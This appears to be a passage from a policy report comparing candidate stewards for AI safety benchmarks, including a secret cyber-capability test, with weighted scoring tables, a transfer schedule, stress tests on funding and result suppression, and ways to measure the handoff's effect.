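| Resistance to capture, 15% | 2: large developers pay and vote | 3: companies only advise, but a government owns it | 4: no group would have a majority |
| Security, 10% | 4: keeps half its prompts private | 3: could hold prompts, but mainly releases open tools | 3: would need new systems |
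| Steady funding, 25% | 4: dues from many members | 4: government owner | 2: donations, unless there is a levy |
| **Total** | **3.45** | **3.00** | **3.15** |

Capture gets a low weight because developers want their models to do well on this benchmark, and customers may notice if a model with a good grade behaves badly. The case for a higher weight is the assurance programme that MLCommons (2026) announced with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It will offer developers practice tests for tuning their models, as well as official tests and a risk label. Google and Microsoft develop models themselves, and BRE's history is a warning against coaching and testing the same customers.

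If the government raises the weight of capture to 25% and cuts the weight of funding to 15%, the non-profit wins by 3.35 to 3.25. A levy would make a bigger difference, because it could raise the non-profit's funding score from 2 to 4 and its total to 3.65 under the original weights. Without a levy, MLCommons is the safer choice, because the non-profit, though fairer, could run out of money and be unable to maintain the standards.

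### A secret test of dangerous cyber capability

The candidates for the cyber test are CAISSI and two organizations that do not exist yet: a contractor-run federal laboratory and an independent non-profit with vetted staff.

| Criterion and weight | CAISSI | Federal laboratory | Independent non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy, 15% | 3: public authority, but too little published | 3: borrows its sponsor's authority | 4: hospitals and insurers could vote |
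| Responsiveness, 15% | 3: skilled staff, but low pay and a small budget | 4: easier hiring once it exists | 3: free to hire, but starts from nothing |
| Resistance to capture, 25% | 2: officials reportedly paused its reports | 3: a contract could protect publication, but the sponsor decides on renewal | 4: no minister or developer controls the board |
| Security, 35% | 4: government systems and staff | 4: can employ cleared staff, but the secrets have to move | 2: no secure site or cleared team yet |
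| Steady funding, 10% | 3: no reported cut, but Congress decides every year | 3: longer contract, but one government pays | 2: donations or voluntary fees |
| **Total** | **3.10** | **3.50** | **2.95** |

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has some experience with hidden test data. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a programme in which another NIST division tests volunteered models on data their developers haven't seen.

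More evidence now supports the score for capture. After the reported pause in June, the American centre and its British counterpart published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). NIST's news list also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, but none of an American model since the pause. This fits the earlier suspicion that publication depends on who made the model.

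The laboratory scores at least as well as CAISSI on every criterion, so no change of weights can put CAISSI ahead. However, the laboratory's score of 3 for capture depends on a contractual right to publish. Without that right, the score should be 2 and the total 3.25. A lead of 0.15 over CAISSI would hardly justify creating a laboratory.

Weighted totals also let a candidate make up for poor security with high legitimacy. This is a problem here because leaked questions would make the test useless, however fair the steward's board is. The government should therefore reject any candidate for this test that scores below 3 on security, which rules out the non-profit until it has a secure site and cleared staff.

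### Changing the weights

In the table below, the last five rows each give one criterion 40% of the weight and the other four 15% each.

| Weights | Reporting protocol | Harmful answers | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ISO/IEC, 3.55 | MLCommons, 3.45 | Laboratory, 3.50 |
| All equal | Network, 3.40 | MLCommons, 3.40 | Laboratory, 3.40 |
| Legitimacy 40% | ISO/IEC, 3.50 | New non-profit, 3.40 | Laboratory, 3.30 |
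| Responsiveness 40% | Network, 3.55 | MLCommons, 3.55 | Laboratory, 3.55 |
| Capture 40% | Network, 3.55 | New non-profit, 3.40 | Laboratory, 3.30 |
| Security 40% | MLCommons, 3.40 | MLCommons, 3.55 | Laboratory, 3.55 |
| Funding 40% | MLCommons, 3.40 | MLCommons, 3.55 | Laboratory, 3.30 |

ISO/IEC wins only when legitimacy matters most, so the government has to decide whether open committees are worth the delay. MLCommons' two wins on the protocol matter little, because a reporting form contains nothing secret and costs little to maintain. For the harmful-answers benchmark, the choice depends on whether the government worries more about developers' influence or about the steward running out of money.

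The laboratory scores highest under all seven sets of weights, although the non-profit comes within 0.05 when legitimacy or capture gets 40% of the weight. Disputing the scores would therefore be a better way to challenge the result than disputing the weights.

An official with a favourite could also choose the weights to suit it. The government should publish the weights before it names the candidates.

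### A transfer calendar for the cyber test

This calendar starts on the laboratory's first day. The government keeps the pass mark and the ten programs with real, unfixed flaws, so 90 programs are due to move. All the time limits are invented.

| Months | Step | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The office lists every copy of the questions and hands over the software and the 30 public programs | Every contributor's contract allows a transfer |
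| 4–9 | Parallel running: both teams test the same open-weight models on the office's computers | The teams' average scores for each model differ by no more than 3 points |
| 10–12 | Trial revision: the laboratory replaces 15 hidden programs and proposes a new time limit | It finishes within 90 days and can explain any shift in the reference scores |
| 13–14 | Outside security check: hired attackers try to steal dummy programs from the laboratory | They fail, or they fail on a second try after repairs |
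| 15 | Transfer of legal rights: the laboratory gets a five-year licence to the name and questions, and the hidden programs move | The contract includes the right to publish |
| 27 | Short review, one year after the transfer | The laboratory has corrected any serious fault |
| 39 | Full review, two years after the transfer | The government renews the plan, changes it or starts looking for another steward |

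The 3-point limit comes from the same calculation used for the standby's yearly rehearsal. With 20 runs each on 90 programs, the difference between the teams' averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of more than 3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

No hidden program leaves the office until the laboratory has passed the security check, so parallel running takes place on government computers, even though it would be more realistic on the laboratory's own.

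The plan is slow. If setting up the laboratory took 17 months, as it did for the Commerce Department's cybersecurity centre, the legal transfer would come 32 months after the first notice. Most of the original questions would be out of date by then, so the laboratory needs to learn how to write good new ones. The trial revision is the best test of whether it can. If the government must shorten the schedule, it should cut the parallel run to three months and keep the revision.

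### Testing the plan against three events

Suppose the laboratory has the same $20 million budget as the steward in the levy example, with $11 million for running costs and $9 million for new questions. The Commerce Department pays $10 million, and two other departments pay $5 million each. If Commerce leaves and its contract requires a year's notice, the laboratory keeps its full budget for one more year. Its income then falls to $10 million, which is $1 million less than its running costs. A reserve of $5.5 million would cover that shortfall and leave $4.5 million for new questions, half the usual amount, for one year.

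So the plan gives the laboratory about two years to find another payer. It would fail if a president wanted the laboratory closed, because all three departments answer to the White House. It stays within the earlier limit of half the budget from any one payer only if each department counts as a separate payer, which is a generous reading.

A demand to withhold results would be harder to handle. Say an American model scores 66, and the White House tells the laboratory not to publish the score. The contract requires the laboratory to publish every score within 30 days, but allows one 60-day delay if publication would help attackers. The laboratory could refuse the order and, if necessary, go to court. But the government could classify the result, and a contract probably couldn't prevent that.

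The laboratory's monthly report should therefore list every completed test, even those without a published score, so that outsiders know what to ask about. The laboratory could also send scores to the British institute, which published the Kimi K3 assessment jointly with the Americans, although Britain might agree to stay silent if an ally asked. These measures make it harder to hide a result unnoticed, but the government could still do it.

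The third event, a new model saturating the test, has just happened to a real steward. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had built the range after April, when a model first completed an easier one. It had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

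According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

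The earlier rules would be too slow for a jump like this. They call for harder programs only when the five best models all score above 90, and then allow 90 days to write them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater of the security firm Armadin said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells this kind of testing, so Slater has a reason to call the public benchmarks useless, but the British result supports the point about speed.

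The laboratory should instead act as soon as one model scores above 90, and keep 30 harder programs ready. If its $9 million question budget buys 60 new programs a year, each costs $150,000 and the reserve costs $4.5 million. That is half the year's budget for programs that might leak or become too easy before anyone uses them. The reserve still seems worth the money, because without it the test could fail to distinguish between the most dangerous models for three months.

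### Measuring whether the handoff worked

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), written for NIST, separates what a standards body does from what changes as a result. Inputs such as experts' time go into activities such as meetings, which produce outputs, mainly documents. Next come outcomes, most importantly adoption of the standard, and then broader goals such as trustworthy AI. Lane warns that counting inputs, activities and outputs is not enough to measure impact. Nobody has yet applied this approach to an AI standard. It was designed for consensus documents, so it needs adapting for a secret test.

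CAISSI's recent work shows why the distinction between outputs and effects matters. In November it published a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is an output. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing. If an agency turned down a model because of a test result, that would be an effect.

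| Activity, easy to count | Effect, worth measuring |
|---|---|
| Protocol versions issued | Share of developers' reports that give attempts, time limits and standard errors |
| Models tested | Releases delayed, safeguards added or purchases refused because of a result |
| Hidden programs replaced | Real attacks with techniques the test failed to cover |
| Appeals heard | Developers that lose an appeal and keep using the test |

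Lane's approach also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the change. Suppose developers added safeguards to 20% of flagged models before the cyber test was handed off and 50% afterward. Over the same period, the share rose from 20% to 40% for a biology test that stayed in government. The handoff's apparent effect is then 10 percentage points rather than 30, because developers were becoming more careful anyway.

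But if each test flagged only ten models in each period, that 10-point estimate would have a standard error of about 28 points. Lane notes that there may be too few cases for a full evaluation and suggests combining several methods. For the cyber test, an outside evaluator should interview the people behind each release decision, ask what they would have done without the test result, and check their answers against documents from the time. The government should pay the evaluator separately from the laboratory. It should also start collecting these records before month 1, while the old office still runs the test, because people's memories of why they released a model will change once they know how it turned out.
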